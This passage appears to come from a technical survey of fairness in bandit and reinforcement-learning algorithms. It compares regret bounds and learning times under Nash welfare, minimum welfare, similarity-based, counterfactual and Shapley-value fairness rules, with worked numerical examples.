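All these measures use $m_t$, which averages over all the ways the trial could go. If one of ten treatments works and the first patient gets one at random, that patient's expected payoff is a tenth of the best, even though the treatment has a 90% chance of being useless. In *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits*, Ghosh (2026) objects that a trial happens only once, so the spread of payoffs within that run is what matters. Ghosh takes the geometric mean of the average payoffs of the arms actually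 chosen, and bounds the regret both on average over runs and with probability $1-\delta$ for a single run.

This stronger guarantee has the same $\sqrt{k/T}$ rate, up to logarithmic factors, but it requires every arm to have an average payoff of at least some $\mu_{\min} > 0$. If an arm's average payoff is zero and the learner tries it even once, the geometric mean of that run is zero. *Nash Regret Guarantees for Linear Bandits* (2023) gives the same reason for working with expected payoffs. Ghosh's algorithm does not need to know $\mu_{\min}$, and the dependence on $\mu_{\min}$ adds only about $k\ln(1/\mu_{\min})/\epsilon$ rounds. For ten arms, a tolerance of 0.1 and a $\mu_{\min}$ of one millionth, that is about 1,400 rounds on top of 1,000.

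Ghosh's result covers only Nash welfare. For $q > 0$, one trial of an arm worth a thousandth of the best one would count $1{,}000^q$ times as much as a trial of the best arm, or a billion times as much for $q = 3$. A learner usually has to try every arm at least once, so a strict rule could take far longer to satisfy when applied to actual runs than when applied to expected payoffs.

### Several agents who share one environment

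A different problem arises when all of the learner's decisions affect the same people. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal and Gan, 2023) considers $n$ agents who share one MDP but have different rewards, as groups with different needs might when a government distributes vaccines. Under a policy $\pi$, agent $i$ has an expected total reward $V_i(\pi)$ between 0 and $H$ per episode of $H$ steps. Minimum welfare is the lowest of these totals. Gini welfare is a weighted average of them that gives the most weight to the worst-off agent. Nash welfare, as defined in the paper, is the product of the totals rather than their geometric mean.

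Mandal and Gan argue for Nash welfare because, up to rescaling, it is the only measure that satisfies four axioms they consider basic. One axiom requires the measure to rise whenever a change helps one agent and harms nobody. Minimum welfare violates this axiom because it stays the same when only better-off agents gain.

Their learner works out which transition probabilities its data allow and follows the policy that would have the highest welfare under the most favourable of them. For minimum and Gini welfare, its regret over $K$ episodes is of order $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$ up to logarithms, so the average shortfall reaches $\epsilon$ after about

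$$\frac{H^4S^2A}{\epsilon^2}\ \text{episodes}.$$

For 10 states, 5 actions, 20 steps and a tolerance of 1, that is 80 million episodes. The number of agents doesn't change this figure because, as with overlapping groups, one accurate model of the transitions can be used for every agent, and the error in the lowest total is no larger than the largest error for any one agent. If all agents have identical rewards, the problem is the same as for a single agent, for which the lower bound is of order $SAH^2/\epsilon^2$, or 20,000 episodes. Mandal and Gan leave open the gap between 20,000 and 80 million.

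Comparing the agents' totals over all episodes reduces the upper bound for minimum welfare by a factor of $H^2$, to 200,000 episodes in the example. The learner may then favour one agent in some episodes and another in later ones. This suits agents who take part throughout, but it would not protect a patient who takes part only once.

Even so, a learner cannot simply explore for each agent in turn. Cousins and colleagues give an example with three arms. One gives a reward of 1 to agent A and 0 to agent B, another does the reverse, and a compromise arm gives $2/3$ to both. The compromise arm has the highest minimum welfare, since mixing the other two equally gives each agent only $1/2$. But a UCB learner working for either agent alone would probably not try the compromise arm often enough to discover this.

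### Why Nash welfare is harder among agents

For Nash welfare, Mandal and Gan prove that regret is at most of order $nH^{n+1}S\sqrt{AK}$ and, in the worst case, at least of order

$$n\Big(\frac{H}{2}\Big)^{n}\sqrt{SAK}.$$

The lower bound grows exponentially with the number of agents. With 20 steps per episode, adding a third agent to two multiplies the bound by 15 and the number of episodes needed for a fixed tolerance by 225.

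Most of this growth arises because a product of $n$ totals can be as large as $H^n$, so a fixed tolerance becomes much stricter with each additional agent. If the tolerance is instead a share $\eta$ of $H^n$, the upper bound is about $n^2H^2S^2A/\eta^2$ episodes, which is not exponential in $n$. In the problems used to prove the lower bound, all agents receive the same reward, so with a geometric mean these problems would be no harder than problems with one agent.

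The geometric mean has a difficulty of its own, however. Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo (2024), in *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization*, study it in a bandit problem with $k$ arms, each of which gives every agent a separate payoff between 0 and 1. Their algorithm has regret of order $k^{2/n}T^{(n-1)/n}$ for large $T$, which means a learning time of about

$$\frac{k^2}{\epsilon^n}\ \text{rounds}.$$

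With ten arms and a tolerance of 0.1, the learning time is about 10,000 rounds for two agents and ten million for five. There is also a proof that no algorithm can improve the exponent of $T$, so for a given number of agents the learning time must grow as $1/\epsilon^n$ once $\epsilon$ is small enough. If the learner could see the reward every arm would have given in each round, about $k/\epsilon^2$ rounds would be enough for any number of agents.

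Nash welfare is difficult to learn because it is a geometric mean, which changes very steeply near zero. If four agents have a payoff of 1 and the fifth has 0.00001, their geometric mean is 0.1, but if the fifth has 0, the mean is 0. The learner therefore has to detect a difference of 0.00001 in one agent's payoff to know the welfare to within 0.1. Power means with $q > 0$ don't have this problem when the number of agents is fixed. With $q = 1$, the mean in the example is only about 0.00005, and an error in one agent's payoff changes the mean by at most five times the error. The polynomial guarantee for E⁴ requires a limit on this steepness, so it covers minimum welfare, Gini welfare and power means with $q > 0$, but not Nash welfare.

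The order is reversed when fairness applies across rounds. Nash welfare then lengthens learning very little, while larger values of $q$ lengthen it a lot. Each of five agents keeps a weight of one fifth however long the trial runs, but a single round is only one of $T$, so its effect on the geometric mean shrinks quickly as the trial gets longer. A large $q$ keeps that round's weight high for much longer.

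## Fairness that depends on similarity, counterfactuals or contribution

Under most of the rules so far, regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$, so halving the tolerance $\epsilon$ quadruples the learning time with or without fairness. Three papers from 2026 study definitions under which regret can grow as a higher power of $T$. If regret is of order $T^a$, the average loss per round is of order $T^{a-1}$, which falls to $\epsilon$ after about $\epsilon^{-1/(1-a)}$ rounds:

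| Regret | Where it applies | Rounds | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | $\epsilon = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $T^{1/2}$ | Most earlier rules | $1/\epsilon^2$ | 100 | 10,000 |
| $T^{2/3}$ | Counterfactual fairness, selection by contribution, similarity with 4 features | $1/\epsilon^3$ | 1,000 | 1 million |
| $T^{3/4}$ | Similarity with 5 features | $1/\epsilon^4$ | 10,000 | 100 million |
| $T^{4/5}$ | Similarity with 6 features | $1/\epsilon^5$ | 100,000 | 10 billion |

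These figures omit constants and logarithms. They show how fast learning time grows as $\epsilon$ shrinks, but not which rule is harder to learn under, because the three papers define regret differently. For similarity, regret is the reward lost compared with the best fair policy. The counterfactual measure adds the amount by which decisions break the rule. For contributions, regret is the distance between actual and fair selection probabilities.

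### Similar applicants must have similar chances

A lender that approves everyone above a cut-off treats two nearly identical applicants in opposite ways if they fall on either side of it. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012 that similar people should receive similar treatment, and *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* applies this idea to a learner with two arms. Each applicant has $d$ features between 0 and 1, and $p(x)$ is the probability of approving an applicant with features $x$. The policy is fair if

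$$|p(x)-p(x')| \le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

for every pair of possible applicants. With $L = 2$, the approval probabilities of two applicants at a distance of 0.1 may differ by at most 0.2. A smaller $L$ makes the rule stricter, and at $L = 0$ everyone must have the same chance.

The rule does not refer to payoffs, so the lender can check a policy before using it. Both of the paper's algorithms satisfy the rule in every round, with no failure probability $\delta$. But unlike exact fairness, the rule usually rules out the most profitable policy. Suppose there is one feature $x$, applicants are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and approving an applicant is worth $x - 1/2$ more than refusing. The best fair policy approves with probability $1/2 + L(x-1/2)$, cut off at 0 and 1. For $L \ge 1$ it loses $1/(24L^2)$ per applicant, which is 0.010 at $L = 2$ and 0.042 at $L = 1$. Approving everyone with the same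 probability loses 0.125. The paper proves that the loss is of order $1/L^2$ in general once $L$ is large enough. This loss is permanent, but it does not count as regret because regret is measured against the best fair policy.

### Learning who applies

An ordinary lender only needs to know which action pays more for each applicant, but finding the best fair policy also requires knowing how many applicants are on each side of the cut-off. Let $q$ be the approval probability at the cut-off. Raising $q$ means approving more of the good applicants just above the cut-off, but also more of the bad ones just below. If the payoff difference grows steadily with distance from the cut-off and both sides have equally many applicants, the best $q$ is 1/2. With four times as many applicants above as below, it is 2/3. With $d$ features, the cut-off is a surface of $d-1$ dimensions, and the best $q$ can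 vary along it.

The lower bound comes from problems in which the payoff difference is always $x_1 - 1/2$ and only the distribution of applicants is unknown. For three or more features, the proof divides the cut-off surface into $m^{d-1}$ patches. In each patch, the proof randomly chooses whether more applicants fall above or below the cut-off, and the lender should raise or lower $q$ accordingly. Because $q$ can change by only about $L/m$ from one patch to the next, wrong guesses reduce the payoff by on the order of $1/m$ per round. With $m$ about $1/\epsilon$, there are about $\epsilon^{-(d-1)}$ patches, or 100,000 for six features and a tolerance of 0.1. Until the number of rounds roughly matches the number of patches, the lender has seen too few applicants from most patches to do much better than guess.

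In terms of $T$, this regret is of order $T^{(d-2)/(d-1)}$, which is $\sqrt{T}$ with three features and larger with four or more. Each additional feature multiplies the learning time by $1/\epsilon$.

The main algorithm matches this rate up to logarithms:

1. For a number of rounds of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to a logarithm, choose both arms with equal probability.
2. Estimate the payoff formula of each arm. Then find the approval probabilities for all past applicants that would maximise the estimated payoff while respecting the fairness rule for every pair.
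3. Extend these probabilities to all possible applicants, moving towards 0 or 1 as fast as the rule allows on either side of the cut-off.
4. Use this policy, and repeat steps 2 and 3 whenever the number of rounds has doubled.

The rule makes the learner randomise near the cut-off, so it keeps trying both arms and needs no further exploration. This works only if applicants are spread over all combinations of features. For categorical data, where there may be no applicants near the cut-off, the paper gives an optimistic algorithm with the same rate.

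The lender sees every applicant's features whatever it decides, so a lack of exploration does not cause the slower rate. Even a lender that knew both payoff formulas would face the slower rate. A large file of old applications would help, even without records of how the loans turned out.

The theorems hold $L$ fixed, so they do not show how learning time changes as the rule tightens. Learning time cannot keep rising all the way to the strictest rule, $L = 0$, because there the lender only has to learn which arm is better on average. That takes about $1/\epsilon^2$ rounds, regardless of the number of features.

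With three features or fewer, the paper's bound is the usual $\sqrt{T}$, but fairness can still slow learning. In the similar setting of Zhang and Wang, where near ties are rare, regret is of order $\log^2 T$ even under exact fairness, whereas the similarity rule forces regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ in the worst case. This lower bound is proved for $L$ below 1 and distances that add up the differences in all features. All the results assume two arms, linear payoffs and applicants who arrive independently from a fixed distribution. With more arms, there would be a cut-off between every pair.

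In the first simulations, which used four features, regret grew only as about $\sqrt{T}$ because the best $q$ was 1/2 along the whole cut-off. Replacing one feature with a six-level category made the best $q$ vary, and regret then grew as about $T^{0.65}$, close to the predicted $T^{2/3}$. In a separate test on 43,303 census records, the algorithm predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Over 32,768 rounds, raising $L$ from 0.25 to 4 increased the share of correct predictions from 74.3 to 76.8 percent. Because this test used only three features, it is better evidence of the permanent loss from the rule than of slower learning.

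### Would the outcome change with a different protected attribute?

Huh, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Regret for Causal Logistic Bandits with Counterfactual Fairness*, study a rule that compares each person with a hypothetical version of themselves. Suppose an employment office assigns each client to one of $K$ training programmes and earns a reward of 1 if the client finds a job. A programme $a$ is fair for a woman with features $x$ if her chance of finding a job through it would be nearly the same had she been a man:

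$$|r(x,a) - r^G(x,a)| \le \tau.$$

Here $r$ is her actual chance of success, $r^G$ is the hypothetical one and $\tau$ is the tolerance. The hypothetical version changes her sex and whatever it has influenced, such as her work history. A causal model gives the office both sets of features, and the same logistic formula, with $d$ unknown weights, turns either set into a chance of success. The office observes only actual outcomes.

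The loss consists of the reward lost compared with the best fair programme and the total amount by which the chosen programmes exceed $\tau$. The office may break the rule while learning, but each violation adds to its loss, and later slack cannot offset it.

Without a further assumption, learning can be impossible. Suppose that all clients are women, programme 1 gets 75 percent of them into work and programme 2 gets 50 percent. Programme 2 is fair, and the tolerance $\tau$ is 0.125. Had the clients been men, programme 1 would have worked for either 75 or 12.5 percent of them, but the office cannot tell which from anything it observes. If the figure is 75, avoiding programme 1 loses 0.25 per client. If it is 12.5, using programme 1 exceeds the tolerance by 0.5 and gains only 0.25 in reward, so it also loses 0.25 per client. Whatever the office does, its average loss stays at or above 0.125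 in one of the two cases, however many clients it sees. Huh and colleagues therefore assume that random assignments, taken together, provide information about every weight in the formula.

### Paying for the information

Even under this assumption, the informative choices may be the expensive ones. The lower bound uses three actions and two possible cases:

| Action | Reward | Is it fair? | What its outcomes reveal |
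|---|---|---|---|
| High-reward | Highest | Only in one case | Nothing |
| Safe | Slightly lower | Always | Nothing |
| Informative | Much lower | Always | Which case is true |

Let $\alpha$ be the size of the possible violation, up to a constant. A learner that chooses wrongly between the high-reward and safe actions loses on the order of $\alpha$ per round. To find out which is right, it has to try the informative action about $1/\alpha^2$ times, losing at least 0.17 each time. The learner therefore loses on the order of either $1/\alpha^2$ or $\alpha T$. These are equal when $\alpha$ is about $T^{-1/3}$, which makes both of order $T^{2/3}$.

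For a tolerance $\epsilon$, about $1/\epsilon^2$ informative trials are enough to learn which action to choose. But the trials incur a total loss of order $1/\epsilon^2$, so it takes $1/\epsilon^3$ rounds to bring the average loss down to $\epsilon$. An office that ran a separate pilot and did not count the pilot's losses would need only about $1/\epsilon^2$ rounds.

In the proof, $\tau$ shrinks along with $\alpha$, so the rule gets stricter as the time horizon gets longer. The theorem does not directly cover a fixed $\tau$, but an action whose effect is either just below or just above that tolerance would seem to pose the same problem.

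A larger version of the example has many high-reward actions, only one of which is fair in each case. It gives a learning time of order

$$\frac{V_\star\min\{\ln K,\,d\}}{\epsilon^3}\ \text{rounds},$$

where $V_\star$ is large if random assignments reveal little about rewards or about the effect of the protected attribute. In one simulation, shrinking a single feature to an eighth of its size raised $V_\star$ from 2.6 to 21.5, although it changed neither the rewards nor which actions were fair.

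An algorithm by Huh and colleagues matches this rate, up to logarithms and a term that does not grow with $T$. It first chooses actions at random for about $T^{2/3}$ rounds. It then picks the action with the highest optimistic reward estimate among those that might still be fair, given the margins of error. A second version does not need to know $V_\star$, because it returns to random choice whenever the margins of error for the current person are too wide. Both versions allow an action until the data show it is unfair, whereas the group-fairness algorithm starts from a known safe policy.

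The guarantee has a constant of more than eight million when converted into rounds. In experiments, Huh and colleagues used margins of error more than a thousand times narrower than the theory requires. Across 10,000 rounds, their algorithms had smaller total violations than the other learners. Some of those learners earned more than the best fair policy by choosing profitable but unfair actions.

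### Choosing team members by their contribution

In *Meritocratic Fairness via K-Shapley Values in Budgeted Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback*, Sharma, Jain and Dhamal (2026) consider a learner that picks a team of up to $K$ people from $M$ candidates and sees only a noisy measure of the team's total result. Their fairness rule requires the learner to select people in proportion to each person's contribution.

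The Shapley value, from game theory, measures a person's contribution as the average amount they add when people join a group in random order. The standard version includes the group of all $M$ people, which this learner can never try. Sharma and colleagues therefore define the $K$-Shapley value $\phi_i$, which averages over teams of $K$ people that include person $i$. They prove that it is the only measure that satisfies four axioms, including that people who always add the same amount have equal merit and that someone who never adds anything has none.

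Suppose that $K = 2$ and the average results are:

| A alone | B alone | C alone | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

When A joins first, A adds 0.4. Joining after B, A adds 0.3, and after C, 0.4. A's value is 0.375 on average, B's is 0.175 and C's is 0.2. The fair probability of selecting person $i$ is

$$\pi^*_i = \frac{K\phi_i}{\sum_j\phi_j},$$

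provided that this does not exceed 1. A fair learner therefore always selects A, and selects B 47 percent of the time and C 53 percent.

Fairness regret is the total gap between the selection probabilities and these targets, summed over all people and rounds. The learner also has to try smaller teams to measure contributions, so fairness regret scales their probabilities up to the size of a full team. It does not measure the team's results, which the fairness rule can lower by making the learner keep selecting weaker people.

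The lower bound again comes from two cases that the learner can tell apart only through trials that add regret. In both, it picks teams of two from three people, A, B and C. In the first case, A's merit is twice that of B or C, so the fair rule always selects A, together with either B or C. In the second, B and C do better as a pair by a small amount $\Delta$, which slightly lowers A's fair probability. The learner can detect this only by trying B and C together, which leaves out A, whom the fair rule always or nearly always includes. It needs about $1/\Delta^2$ such trials, and without them it misses the fair probabilities by an amount of order $\Delta$ in every round. As with counterfactual fairness, this leads to regret of order $T^{2/3}$.

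When there are more candidates, each team has less effect on a person's merit. The lower bound on regret is divided by the number of full-size teams that include a given person, which is 3,876 for teams of five from 20 candidates. The bound therefore establishes the growth rate for very small $\epsilon$ but gives little information about moderate tolerances.

Two algorithms match the exponent of $T$. MURaS compares random teams before and after a person joins, about $T^{2/3}$ times per person, and then selects people in proportion to its estimates of their merit. Its guaranteed learning time is of order $(KM)^3/\epsilon^3$ if the merits add up to about 1, or about a billion rounds for teams of five from 20 candidates and a tolerance of 0.1. IW-KSVFair starts selecting people by estimated merit much earlier and mixes in a few random teams. It gives more weight to results from teams it rarely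 picks, which keeps its estimates unbiased. Its guaranteed learning time grows only as $(KM)^2$, but also as the inverse cube of the smallest merit.

Sharma and colleagues tested both algorithms on 20 simulated candidates and on a Facebook network of 534 people, where the learner chose ten people to spread a message. Over as many as 100 million rounds, the regret of both grew at close to $T^{2/3}$, and IW-KSVFair had the lower regret. One run of its exact version on the 20 candidates took about 21 hours. An approximation took 80 seconds and did nearly as well, but it has no proven guarantee.

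Fairness is not the only reason for the $T^{2/3}$ rate. Sharma and colleagues cite a lower bound of the same order for a learner that only maximises the team's result and also sees only the total. Fairness has a larger effect when people can be ranked regardless of their teammates. An ordinary learner can then drop the weakest candidates early, which reduces its regret to order $\sqrt{T}$. A fair learner has to keep selecting them and needs to know how much each contributes.
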